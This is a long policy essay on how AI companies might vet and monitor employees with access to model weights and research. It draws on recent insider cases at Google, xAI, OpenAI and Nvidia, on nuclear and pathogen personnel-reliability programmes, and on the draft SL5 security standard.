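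The China Initiative is an imperfect guide because it prosecuted individuals and did not exclude anyone from a job by nationality. AI companies also pay far more than universities, which may persuade people to put up with more. But a rule that shut Mei out of her own company's best models would affect her work every day, whereas most scientists never dealt with a prosecutor. If she left for a Chinese competitor, she would take what she remembers with her, and the rule would have caused some of the loss it was meant to prevent.

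### A graduated alternative

Khawam and Schnabel, writing just after the June episode, want companies to match the depth of vetting to what an employee can access. They would build this into the technology control plans that other industries already use. The table shows their proposal and what role, if any, nationality still plays at each step.

| Staff | Proposed treatment | What nationality still does |
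|---|---|---|
| Most employees | Check immigration status and government watch lists | Shows whose access could count as an export |
| People who query unreleased models or run biological or cyber evaluations | Review substantive contacts with countries of concern | Returns indirectly, through relatives and travel |
| The few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards | Detailed questionnaire, the federal adjudicative guidelines and continuous vetting | Counts among other facts, such as debts |
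| Chinese nationals whose work reaches controlled technology | Individual licence, or exclusion where ITAR applies | Triggers the licence, and can decide the outcome |

For most staff, the proposal removes the presumption. If Mei were a product engineer, the company would record her status and let her work. If she ran ordinary tests on an unreleased model, it would ask about her travel, business interests and contacts, and decide based on her answers. Both results are much better for her than the order of 12 June, which would have treated her the same in either job. They are also better for security, because the company could focus on the people who can do the most harm.

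The presumption still applies in the most sensitive jobs. If Mei applied to run biological-weapons evaluations, the company might have to refuse her however well she did in the review, because the State Department would deny the licence. Khawam and Schnabel acknowledge this and say a good plan would confine the burden to "a small set of roles". That is a fair claim about roles, but it may be less comforting to the researchers concerned, because those roles can be the ones that lead to senior jobs, and China is the largest foreign source of elite AI researchers.

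Khawam and Schnabel also leave unclear how much of the scheme would apply to Americans. They describe vetting that depends on an employee's access, which suggests the same review for everyone in the role. But they present it as a way of managing foreign staff under export law, and a company that did only what the law requires could leave out employees who are citizens. That company would examine Mei's contacts but miss Nadia's brother, or the American engineer who secretly owes money to a foreign firm. Asking everyone with access to the weights the same questions would cost little more and would catch ties that a passport does not reveal.

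A company cannot remove the rest of the presumption by itself, because it comes from the licensing rules. Khawam and Schnabel want the government to help with the vetting and to publish a clear framework, so that companies don't have to infer the rules from letters to their competitors. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already promises some help with vetting. The government could keep intelligence about a person's contacts to itself and send the company only a recommendation, which might also ease a conflict with California's law on background reports. That would give Mei a judgement based on evidence, though she might not be able to see or answer it. For weapons-related work, the State Department would also have to let American companies use something like the contacts test it already accepts from foreign ones. Until it does, a Chinese researcher at a British defence contractor may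 get an individual assessment that she could not get for similar work in San Francisco.

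## What insider cases at AI and chip companies show

Four recent cases at AI and chip companies offer a rough test of role grades and individual checks. The relevant questions for each case are what access the role gave, what grade the role would have deserved, what evidence about the person existed beforehand, and what exposed the conduct. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of theft, a former xAI researcher faces a civil complaint, and Abdulrahman Alfozan is awaiting trial. By early December 2026, nobody had charged Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with a crime.

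### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its AI supercomputers. From May 2022 until spring 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages of material at his trial. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026), the material included detailed chip designs and software that makes thousands of chips work together. These secrets concern the machines that train a model, not the model's weights.

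In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August but left those for theft. He wrote that the evidence did not prove Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day, although the standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, which officials can do without proving espionage in court.

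A company that graded posts only by access to weights would have given Ding's post a low grade. If it counted everything he could disclose, a grade of noncritical-sensitive seems about right, or a higher one if he could see a complete design by himself. But an investigation at hiring would have come about three years before the first known upload, and the business ties that mattered later apparently did not exist yet.

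According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that the Chinese start-up Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer several months after he began moving files. When the Justice Department first indicted him, Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reported that the offer came first. If Mint's account is right, a rule requiring staff to report outside jobs would not have prevented the first uploads, though it might have stopped later ones. The rule would also have depended on Ding's honesty, and prosecutors said he told Google about neither Rongshu nor Zhisuan, the company he founded in China in 2023. They also alleged that he had an intern use his Google badge while Ding was in China, to make it look as if he was at the office.

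Coverage of the trial does not make clear how Google first found out. The uploads went on for about a year, and Ding could still download the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left. Blocking transfers of sensitive files to personal accounts would have made this much harder, whether or not anyone at Google knew about his start-up.

### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

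xAI sued its former researcher Xuechen Li in August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) describes him as one of its first 20 or so engineers, who helped train the Grok model and had access to components across all of the company's technology. His post would have been critical-sensitive on almost any reading. xAI also says that it runs background checks on staff who may access its data. If it checked Li, it evidently found no reason to keep him out.

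According to xAI, Li received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares on 25 July 2025 and copied confidential files to a personal storage system the same day. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On 1 August he signed a statement that he had returned everything. xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of logs from security software.

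All of this is xAI's account. The company also says that Li admitted taking the files, in writing and with his lawyer present, but that is xAI's description and not a court finding. Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI did not point to any misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). In June she dismissed an amended version without letting xAI try again. Her rulings concerned OpenAI's conduct, so they did not settle whether Li took anything.

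Many companies cut off an employee's access at resignation. If xAI's dates are right, this would not have stopped Li, who allegedly copied the files three days before he resigned. xAI knew about his earlier share sales because it had arranged them, but they were a weak warning sign, since many loyal employees sell shares. xAI's log review found the copying even though, xAI says, Li tried to delete his system logs and disguise the files. But the review came 17 days after the copying, too late to keep the files inside the company.

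### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, although the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* reports that the model sells for $24 on Amazon. The company then put a camera in the room. According to the complaint, the camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October, and security staff found a similar device that day in a bag with his identification.

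The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October on a charge of intercepting oral communications, and he pleaded not guilty on 6 November. He had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

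Alfozan's post as a product engineer would normally get a moderate-risk grade, and a review of his computer permissions might not have raised it. Prosecutors say that he had no authority to enter the room, which only executives and their assistants could book. If they are right, he needed no special access to the company's systems. His job got him into the building, and he could apparently walk into a room where executives discussed research and met government officials. A grade based on access to model weights would have missed this risk. To catch it, OpenAI would have had to grade the room as well as the jobs, and then lock the room, watch its door or search it regularly.

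There was more evidence about Alfozan as an individual, but much of it was ambiguous. He had no criminal record and had been a permanent resident since 2020. His public career included a role as a venture partner at a Riyadh investment firm, and he had spoken on a podcast about eventually returning to Saudi Arabia. According to the prosecutors' memorandum described in CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly encouraged him over WhatsApp to return and join a Saudi AI initiative. He reportedly agreed, but wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares vested.

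A reviewer checking his foreign contacts could easily have found the investment firm and might then have asked about the rest. But a reasonable reviewer might still have cleared him, because OpenAI was itself meeting Saudi officials and many immigrants keep business ties in the country where they grew up.

His alleged searches at work were more suspicious. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* reports, citing the Financial Times, that he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, for details of the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. He might have had an innocent reason to be curious, but a security team could at least have asked him why he wanted to know, without reading his private messages.

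There is still little evidence about motive. The complaint against the OpenAI engineer does not establish that the Saudi government directed or took part in the alleged recording, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) reports that prosecutors left open whether he wanted to help a foreign government, improve his own business prospects or both. In November they said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, stolen trade secrets or work as a foreign agent.

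On 24 November a prosecutor told the court that Alfozan's computer contained trade-secret material and that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings. Judge Alex Tse still released him on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" before the court, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The defence has described him as an overly curious tinkerer. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

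Antena 3 reports that staff found the device during a routine check. Prosecutors think he had installed it only about two days earlier, but they also allege that he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. If both claims are true, staff found this device quickly, but most of the recordings came from an earlier installation or another device that nobody noticed at the time.

### Jensen Huang at Nvidia

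Jensen Huang leads Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a businesswoman close to him, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. Megaspeed had already been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. China denies that she has links to its intelligence services.

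Huang acknowledged an affair with her in a message to employees on 8 November. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he said he had not known her to be a spy and did not believe he had given her sensitive information, according to The Korea Times' *US senators grill Nvidia CEO over affair with alleged Chinese spy* (2026). He also said he had not reported the relationship to Nvidia's board or the government, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He accepted that people had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. The Justice Department is investigating.

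Huang has admitted the affair and his failure to report it. No court has yet tested the allegations of an intelligence role for Alice Huang and of smuggling by Megaspeed.

A chief executive's post would be critical-sensitive, mostly because of his authority. Jensen Huang could affect national security without copying a chip design. He could influence which customers Nvidia supplied, and he had lobbied the government for months before it agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. There is no public evidence that Alice Huang affected any of these decisions, but someone who had compromised a chief executive could try to.

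The relationship would have been a problem even if American officials are wrong about her. She was an executive at a major customer, so Huang had a conflict of interest that a company could identify without secret intelligence. A rule requiring executives to report such relationships to the board would have covered this one, provided Huang followed the rule. An engineer's manager and colleagues may notice if she breaks a similar rule, but at the top of a company, the people most likely to notice usually work for the person who broke it.

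Senior staff are also more valuable for spies to recruit. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the chip-equipment maker ASML, estimates in The Straits Times' *Help wanted* that 90% of companies completely ignore the risk of a spy targeting an executive, because the idea reminds people of James Bond. His figure is an impression, not a survey result. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security staff, adds that security teams "don't have a veto" over what executives do in private.

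The aftermath shows how hard it is to judge a leader by the same standard as everyone else. Huang resigned on 12 November, and five days later the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues describe how President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors, who had reversed their decision by 23 November. The administration assured board members that Huang had not compromised national security. Nvidia had meanwhile lost roughly $1 trillion in market value. Some of that fall presumably reflected the scandal, but a board that expects such losses will want very strong evidence before it removes a chief executive.

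A much less disruptive option is to limit what Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, can do alone. Huang says Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after someone blocked inspections of its shipments. The lawyer did not have to decide whether Huang was trustworthy. Nvidia could also require other people to approve any sale to a customer with whom an executive has a personal relationship.

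### Putting the cases side by side

The grades below are illustrative, like those for the eight roles at an imaginary AI company.

| Person and status | Access the role gave | Likely grade | Evidence beforehand | What exposed the conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding: convicted of theft, appealing | Designs and software for AI supercomputers | Noncritical-sensitive or higher | Outside roles he did not disclose | Unclear from trial coverage |
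| Li: civil allegations | Nearly all of xAI's technology | Critical-sensitive | Share sales and a new job, both common | Routine log review, after 17 days |
| Alfozan: awaiting trial | The building and internal tools, but not the executive room | Moderate risk | Saudi ties and searches about meetings | Routine check, then a camera |
| Huang: no charge | Authority over the whole company | Critical-sensitive | A relationship with a customer's executive | Press report on US intelligence findings |

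Grading by role would have flagged Li and Huang, and probably Ding, but not Alfozan. Even a high grade would have achieved little if it led only to an investigation at hiring. Li allegedly copied the files 17 months after he joined xAI, and staff found the recorder about 14 months after Alfozan joined OpenAI. The grades would have been more useful as a reason to restrict copying or repeat the checks.

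Financial checks would probably have missed Li and Alfozan as well. Li had just sold shares worth millions, while Alfozan earned $385,000 a year and had received a $2.2 million equity grant when he joined.

The more useful evidence concerned what people did at work. xAI's log review and OpenAI's room check also had the advantage that a company can run them without first suspecting a particular employee or assuming that a certain kind of person is dangerous. In the Huang case, by contrast, the crucial claim came from intelligence that Nvidia could hardly have collected itself. A government that has such information can help only if it tells someone at the company who can act on it.

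### What would survive an acquittal

Four cases are too few to show how common such insiders are or which traits predict them. Like Herbig's study of spies, they include only people whose conduct somebody noticed. Some suspects also leave before a court can test the evidence. Ali Alzabarah, a former Twitter employee accused by US prosecutors of helping Saudi officials, left the country before they could charge him.

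Adding more indictments would make the sample larger, but every case in it would still be one that somebody detected. For example, the Justice Department has charged three other Silicon Valley engineers with conspiring to steal secrets from Google and other companies, and says they moved data to unauthorised locations, including Iran (US Department of Justice, *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*).

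The cases are particularly weak evidence about whether nationality predicts wrongdoing. Foreign connections may make prosecutors and journalists more interested in a case, so such cases could be overrepresented. Alfozan was reportedly OpenAI's only Saudi employee, and a rate of wrongdoing based on one person is not meaningful. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, before the first known upload, so the export rules on foreign persons would not have applied to him.

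Charges can also fail, as seven of the 14 counts against Ding already have. If Alfozan's defence succeeds, his ties to Saudi Arabia may prove irrelevant to the case, and a company that changed its hiring rules because of his arrest would have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

But some conclusions do not depend on who is guilty. Somebody left a recorder in a room where OpenAI's executives met, so a company that protects only its weights and code leaves valuable conversations exposed. The chip and data-centre designs in the Ding case would have been worth protecting even if he had never uploaded them. Huang has said that he did not tell Nvidia's board about his relationship with an executive at a major customer. The board could not rely on its chief executive to report his own conflict of interest, even if Alice Huang never worked for Chinese intelligence.

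## Schemes that combine both kinds of check

A check at hiring would have come too early for Linwei Ding, Xuechen Li or Abdulrahman Alfozan. Even Alfozan, who had the shortest service of the three, had been at OpenAI for about 14 months when staff found the recorder. American nuclear weapons sites and laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens face the same problem. Their rules require a review of anyone in certain posts, repeated for as long as the person stays in the post.

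### Annual reviews for nuclear workers

The Department of Energy runs the Human Reliability Program for people who could steal, damage or set off a nuclear weapon. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004), the programme covers posts whose holders work on nuclear explosives, have access to Category I nuclear material (roughly, enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb), or know the weak points in the protection of weapons or material in transit. Officials can nominate other posts that could have a significant impact on national security or cause "unacceptable damage".

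Before nominating a post for the programme, a manager must analyse the risk it poses. If stricter physical or administrative controls would make the nomination unnecessary, the site must adopt them where practicable. The department therefore prefers to change the job rather than examine the person, at least for borderline posts.

Everyone in the programme needs a Q access authorisation, the Department of Energy's equivalent of a top-secret clearance. They also go through four reviews at the start and again every year. The supervisor reports any concerns from personal knowledge, such as deceit, repeated money trouble, hostility towards colleagues or signs of unusual stress. The medical assessment covers physical and mental health. The management evaluation includes random drug and alcohol tests, with at least one of each every 12 months. The fourth review is a security review by the department.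 Some posts also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph, but the department's *What Is the HRP?* explains that this evaluation is no longer a general requirement.

A few rules leave the reviewers almost no discretion. Anyone who has taken a hallucinogen in the past five years, or has had flashbacks from taking one earlier, is ineligible. Only an under secretary can approve an exemption. People with nuclear explosive duties may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before a scheduled shift. As with clearances, officials resolve any doubt about a person in favour of security or safety.

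Between reviews, members must report their own problems and any behaviour that suggests a colleague in the programme is unreliable. An official can remove someone temporarily and reinstate them when they meet the requirements again. Temporary removal makes it easier to act on a weak warning, because the official doesn't have to choose between ignoring it and ending a career.

Suppose Nadia, the researcher with the debt and the brother abroad, worked in such a programme, and two years after her clearance her marriage ended and she stopped repaying the debt. Her supervisor might notice the strain at the next annual review, and Nadia would have a duty to mention it sooner. But a supervisor who likes her may put the strain down to the divorce and write nothing, and Nadia may keep quiet for fear of losing her job.

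The programme also covers risks other than disloyalty. A drunk or exhausted technician is dangerous near a nuclear explosive even if he is loyal, which explains much of the emphasis on health, alcohol and drugs. An AI company that copied these parts of the programme would need its own reason for them.

### Fixed bars and local judgement for pathogens

The US government keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred several groups of people from possessing them. The barred groups include fugitives, unlawful drug users, people who have been committed to a mental institution, people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and anyone under indictment for or convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The law also bars nationals of countries the US lists as state sponsors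 of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents.

These are conclusive presumptions, so a scientist with a twenty-year-old fraud conviction cannot get access by showing that she has led a blameless life since. Another law, passed in 2002, required the FBI to compare each applicant's details with criminal, immigration, terrorism and other records. This check is quicker and more consistent than an adjudicator's judgement of the whole person, but it can find only what some authority has already recorded.

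Since 2012, the rules have been stricter for Tier 1 agents, the most dangerous group, which includes anthrax and Ebola. A laboratory must assess each person's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing it afterwards. It must also have procedures for staff to report their own problems and those of colleagues. The government decides whether a fixed rule bars someone from access, while the laboratory, which sees people at work, judges their suitability.

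Each laboratory has considerable freedom in how it assesses scientists, so a university and a military institute may ask quite different questions about the same person. Each can suit the assessment to its work, but a scientist whom one laboratory found unsuitable might pass at another, particularly if the two do not exchange information.

### What the army could have known about Bruce Ivins

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent two decades at the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence against him.

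With a federal court's permission, a group of psychiatrists and other specialists under Gregory Saathoff then studied Ivins's psychiatric records. The *Report of the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel*, which became public in 2011, describes a long history of mental illness, stalking and burglary that began before the army hired him. The panel thought this history should have kept him from getting a security clearance or access to anthrax. Ivins had hidden much of it, but the panel found that the disqualifying information was in his medical records and that officials could have obtained it before 2001 if they had pursued it.

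The institute had a process for judging individuals, but nobody using it put the available facts together. That is a different failure from missing an insider who has no record of trouble, and Paul Martin's proposed working group, in which departments pool their evidence, is meant to prevent it.

The panel had the advantage of hindsight because it examined Ivins's past knowing what the FBI believed he had done. Many scientists have had psychiatric treatment and are no danger to anyone. A laboratory that treated a diagnosis as a warning would flag many of them and might discourage them from seeking help. Burglary and stalking are better grounds for refusal because they are things a person did, and they would be a concern even in someone without a diagnosis.

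The scientific evidence is still in dispute. Genetic tests led the FBI to a flask of spores, labelled RMR-1029, that Ivins kept. The National Research Council reviewed the FBI's science and concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores in the letters came from. The genetic results were consistent with the flask but did not point to it as firmly as the Justice Department had claimed. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office criticised the statistical basis of the tests. Neither body judged whether Ivins was guilty. The Justice Department, which had also relied on other evidence, stood by its conclusion.

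Ivins may have been innocent, so the case cannot prove that better vetting would have prevented the attack. Even so, the army let a man with a history of burglary and stalking handle anthrax because it did not check information it could have obtained.

Investigators also emphasized the evenings Ivins spent alone in his laboratory before the letters went out. Whether or not he prepared them then, someone working there alone could have. A two-person rule would have made this harder for any scientist in the building, including one whose medical records raised no concerns.

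### The biosecurity board's advice

After Ivins died, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether it should create a national reliability programme, like the nuclear one, for everyone with access to select agents. The board advised against it in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009).

The board's main objection to such programmes was that psychological tests and similar measures had not been shown to predict who would later do harm well enough to justify the burden on laboratories. It also worried that intrusive checks would drive scientists away from research on the diseases an attacker might use. It preferred to strengthen existing screening and encourage a culture in which researchers take responsibility for security and report worrying behaviour.

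Many of the board's members were research scientists, whose institutions would have had to run the programme, and they may have been more alert to its drawbacks than to its benefits. Evidence is also lacking partly because these attacks are so rare. A programme that stopped one attacker every thirty years could go a decade without stopping anyone, and during that time it would look the same as a programme that didn't work. The board was therefore right not to assume that an intrusive scheme works just because nuclear sites use one.

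The board also wanted the government to shorten the list of agents or rank them by risk. The Tier 1 rules ranked them and required ongoing suitability assessment for people with access to the top group. This was a compromise between the board's position and a programme for everyone, and resembles what several people now propose for AI companies.

### The draft SL5 standard

The Security Level 5 Task Force published the most detailed of these proposals as a draft in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues imagine state attackers who spend up to $1 billion over several years. Under the draft, a company would review every position's Sensitivity Level (SenL) each year, or sooner if the duties changed significantly. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of model weights.

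| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure packet and baseline checks | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure packet and deeper checks | More intensive | Also to report foreign contacts and limit outside work |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | More intensive again | Also to give notice of travel and work under two-person approval |
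| SenL-5 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Close monitoring of activity on the most restricted systems | Also to follow special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure packet is a "Private SF-86", based on the government's security questionnaire but limited to sources a private company can lawfully use. The draft requires a packet at every level, which seems excessive for SenL-1, since a receptionist with no access to research would have to fill in a version of a form that even officials find confusing.

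The draft also restricts what even a trusted custodian can do alone. The protected network exists only inside "Red Zones", hardened rooms without windows or wireless devices. Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A SenL-4 engineer needs a continuous escort, and the company logs everything she does there. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues justify this partly by arguing that private vetting is weak against sophisticated adversaries.

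Employees at SenL-1 would repeat the screening every 18 months, and those at SenL-5 every 13 months. A move to a more sensitive job, or a warning from monitoring, would trigger a new screening earlier. The intervals differ by only five months, although a custodian could do much more damage than a receptionist. A company of 3,000 people would have to rescreen about 2,000 of them a year even if everybody were at SenL-1.

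The 2025 and 2026 cases suggest that the rescreening timetable alone would add little. If xAI had placed Li at SenL-5, his first rescreening would have come about four months before he allegedly copied the files, when the main thing to find would have been share sales that xAI itself had arranged. Alfozan, at SenL-1, would have been due for rescreening in January 2027, the month his trial is scheduled to start. For both men, the draft's monitoring and its limits on copying and entry would have mattered more.

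Repeated screening also makes it more likely that an honest employee will be wrongly flagged. Suppose each screening wrongly flags 5% of honest staff, as in the earlier example. A SenL-5 employee who stays for five years goes through one initial screening and four more. If the mistakes were independent, she would have about a 23% chance of at least one false flag. The real figure would probably be lower, because screenings would tend to flag the same people each time for the same complicated finances. Still, a company that suspends everyone a screening flags would eventually suspend a good many of its honest custodians. It needs something like the nuclear programme's procedure for temporary removal and reinstatement.

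The draft does not contain enough detail for a company to run the scheme. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact definition of each level, the criteria for passing and the conditions for provisional access to a separate SenL Framework Document, dated November 2025. The criteria for passing matter most to the employee, because without them two companies could both follow the draft and reach opposite decisions about Nadia.

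Thiergart and colleagues call the five levels the best feasible private approximation to a government clearance but leave open whether that is good enough. If it isn't, they see three ways to involve the government: classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or new legal powers. They also have not settled how to screen people who are not US citizens or who work in foreign offices, or whether state privacy laws would allow the monitoring.

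### Help from the government

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the president signed on 5 June, offers a limited form of such help. It gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies for securing the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with shared threat intelligence, joint exercises and better protection for data centres.

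The memorandum doesn't specify which employees the government would check, what standard it would use, or whether a refused employee could see the reasons or appeal. It creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court, and it depends on existing law and available money. A company can decline to take part. An AI company would therefore need a further agreement before it could build its access rules around the offer.

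Just Security suggests that the government keep its intelligence and send the company only a recommendation. The memorandum's wording would allow this. Companies would benefit from counterintelligence they cannot collect themselves, but they would depend on a judgement they could not check. If a manager received a negative recommendation about Nadia with no reasons, he would struggle to weigh it against everything he had seen of her at work.

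For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements in AI security. Adapting government background checks for sensitive AI staff came tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not reach the top ten for importance. The group was small, but its ranking suggests that even people who favour better vetting expect more from other measures, such as a national strategy to deter theft or hardware that protects model weights.

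The proposal has five parts. Congress would give vetting at AI companies a legal basis. The National Security Agency's AI Security Center would warn companies about how foreign states approach their staff. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would help more AI companies obtain facility clearances, which a company needs for classified work. Companies would build their own clearance-like systems for unclassified work. Standards bodies would develop SL5 further.

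Facility clearances would solve only part of the problem. They let a company seek clearances for staff who do classified work, and the rules for contractors forbid requesting more clearances than that work requires. An engineer who guards the weights of a commercial model may never handle a classified document. Gekker and colleagues recognise this gap and describe an alternative in which the government conducts a tailored investigation, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. This is more promising for most AI staff because it supplies the missing evidence without applying the whole clearance system.

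They also warn that overly strict vetting can slow research, put off talented applicants and leave a company dependent on the one person who has the right clearance. If a company has only two SenL-5 custodians, for example, and one falls ill, it can't carry out any operation that needs both.

The agenda relies on two cases to show why ordinary checks fail. One is the case of Ding, whose espionage convictions the judge threw out in August 2026. The other is that of North Korean operatives who got American technology jobs under stolen identities, and it is the stronger argument for verifying an applicant's identity. The agenda is also less independent of the SL5 draft than it may appear. The draft's acknowledgements name three of the agenda's authors, Gil Gekker, Vijay Bolina and Omer Nevo. The agenda's three authors employed by the security firm Irregular also disclose that the firm may profit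 from some of the recommendations, including those on standards.

### What the companies say they do

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the EU's Code of Practice, so each has promised to run background checks on staff who can read or alter unreleased weights. Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, announcing that two people would have to authorise access to the weights and that it would limit how much data could leave the systems holding them. OpenAI has described tighter control of access to its weights. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels to express the security goals in its Frontier Safety Framework.

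Most of these statements concern restrictions on posts and systems. They give little idea of why a company would refuse a particular person, or how it would treat an employee whose circumstances changed after hiring. Companies have some reason to withhold this information, since a published list of warning signs would help a foreign intelligence service choose recruits who show none of them.

A promise to vet staff also does not prove that the vetting takes place or works. xAI says it runs background checks on people who may access its data, but it also says that one of its first engineers took its files without permission. The contractors who used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without its biological filters had access that Anthropic had not meant to give them, so a background check designed around their official jobs would not have been deep enough. These incidents show that an outsider cannot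 infer from the existence of a policy that it covers the people it needs to cover, though neither shows that the companies broke a promise.

Work on standards provides no verification either. Anthropic's deputy head of security, OpenAI's head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind contributed to the SL5 draft, but Thiergart and colleagues state that contributors do not necessarily endorse it. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the task force, says that current best practice at frontier companies falls short of SL5. It expects that AI will probably be able to automate AI research before companies reach that level.

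*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that a company could give outsiders, as evidence, a summary of its pre-hiring checks for high-risk roles and a report of every breach of security rules by staff, malicious or not. The paper also counts a low number of flagged employees as reassuring, provided the vetting is thorough. The number alone can't show that it is, because poor vetting would also flag few people. An auditor would learn more by submitting invented applicants with known problems, such as a false employer or an undeclared foreign business, and seeing how many the company caught.

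### What an AI company could copy

Making a post less dangerous before examining its holder is the nuclear programme's least intrusive idea and its most useful one for an AI company. This is easier to do with software than at a weapons plant. If a company required a second person's approval wherever it could, perhaps only a few dozen people would still need annual interviews and financial questions, few enough for the company to review properly.

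Annual reviews by supervisors would transfer less well. At a nuclear site, a supervisor may see the same technician every day for years. A manager at an AI company may know an engineer mainly through messages and video calls, and may have joined after her, so the manager cannot say much about whether she seems withdrawn or under strain. A company that hires remotely may not even be sure who an employee is. According to Gekker and colleagues, some of the North Korean operatives used AI-generated images and ran "laptop farms", rooms of company computers inside the United States that they controlled from elsewhere. A company could require anyone with sensitive access to prove their identity in person and work on site. The Red Zones in the SL5 draft would have this effect, but researchers who took the job because they could live elsewhere might leave.

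A company that needs to hire quickly can start a new employee on a monitored interface and give her more access as it finishes its checks and gets to know her. The SL5 draft allows provisional access during vetting if the company adds other controls. The danger is that provisional access quietly becomes permanent, especially when a team is about to release a model and doesn't want to interrupt its best engineer's work.

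The nuclear programme requires a Q authorisation, which is generally open only to US citizens, so an AI company's foreign staff would generally be ineligible. Under the more flexible pathogen rules, Mei, the Chinese engineer on a work visa, could pass the fixed bars for handling anthrax, because China is not on the list of state sponsors of terrorism. Her laboratory would then have to judge her suitability individually. At an AI company, however, she might need a licence under the export rules to see controlled technology. To treat its foreign staff fairly, an AI company would do better to copy the pathogen laboratories, with a short list of fixed bars and an assessment of everyone in the most sensitive posts.

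An AI company should be slower to copy the medical examinations and drug tests used at weapons plants, where a moment of impaired judgement could cause an explosion. Having taken a hallucinogen four years ago may break a rule that matters at such a plant, but it is very weak evidence of whether an engineer would sell model weights. Testing for it would use up goodwill that the company needs for more relevant questions, and staff who fear medical scrutiny may avoid treatment. The company could instead offer confidential help and ask managers to report specific conduct, such as threats or repeated attempts to get around access controls.

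Reporting by colleagues is worth copying, if employees trust how the company will respond. An employee is more likely to mention a friend's gambling debts when she expects the company to offer him different work for a few months than when she expects it to fire him. Many staff at AI companies openly disagree with their employer about safety. Unless the company defines reportable conduct narrowly, colleagues may report each other's opinions, and the scheme could identify critics instead of insider threats.

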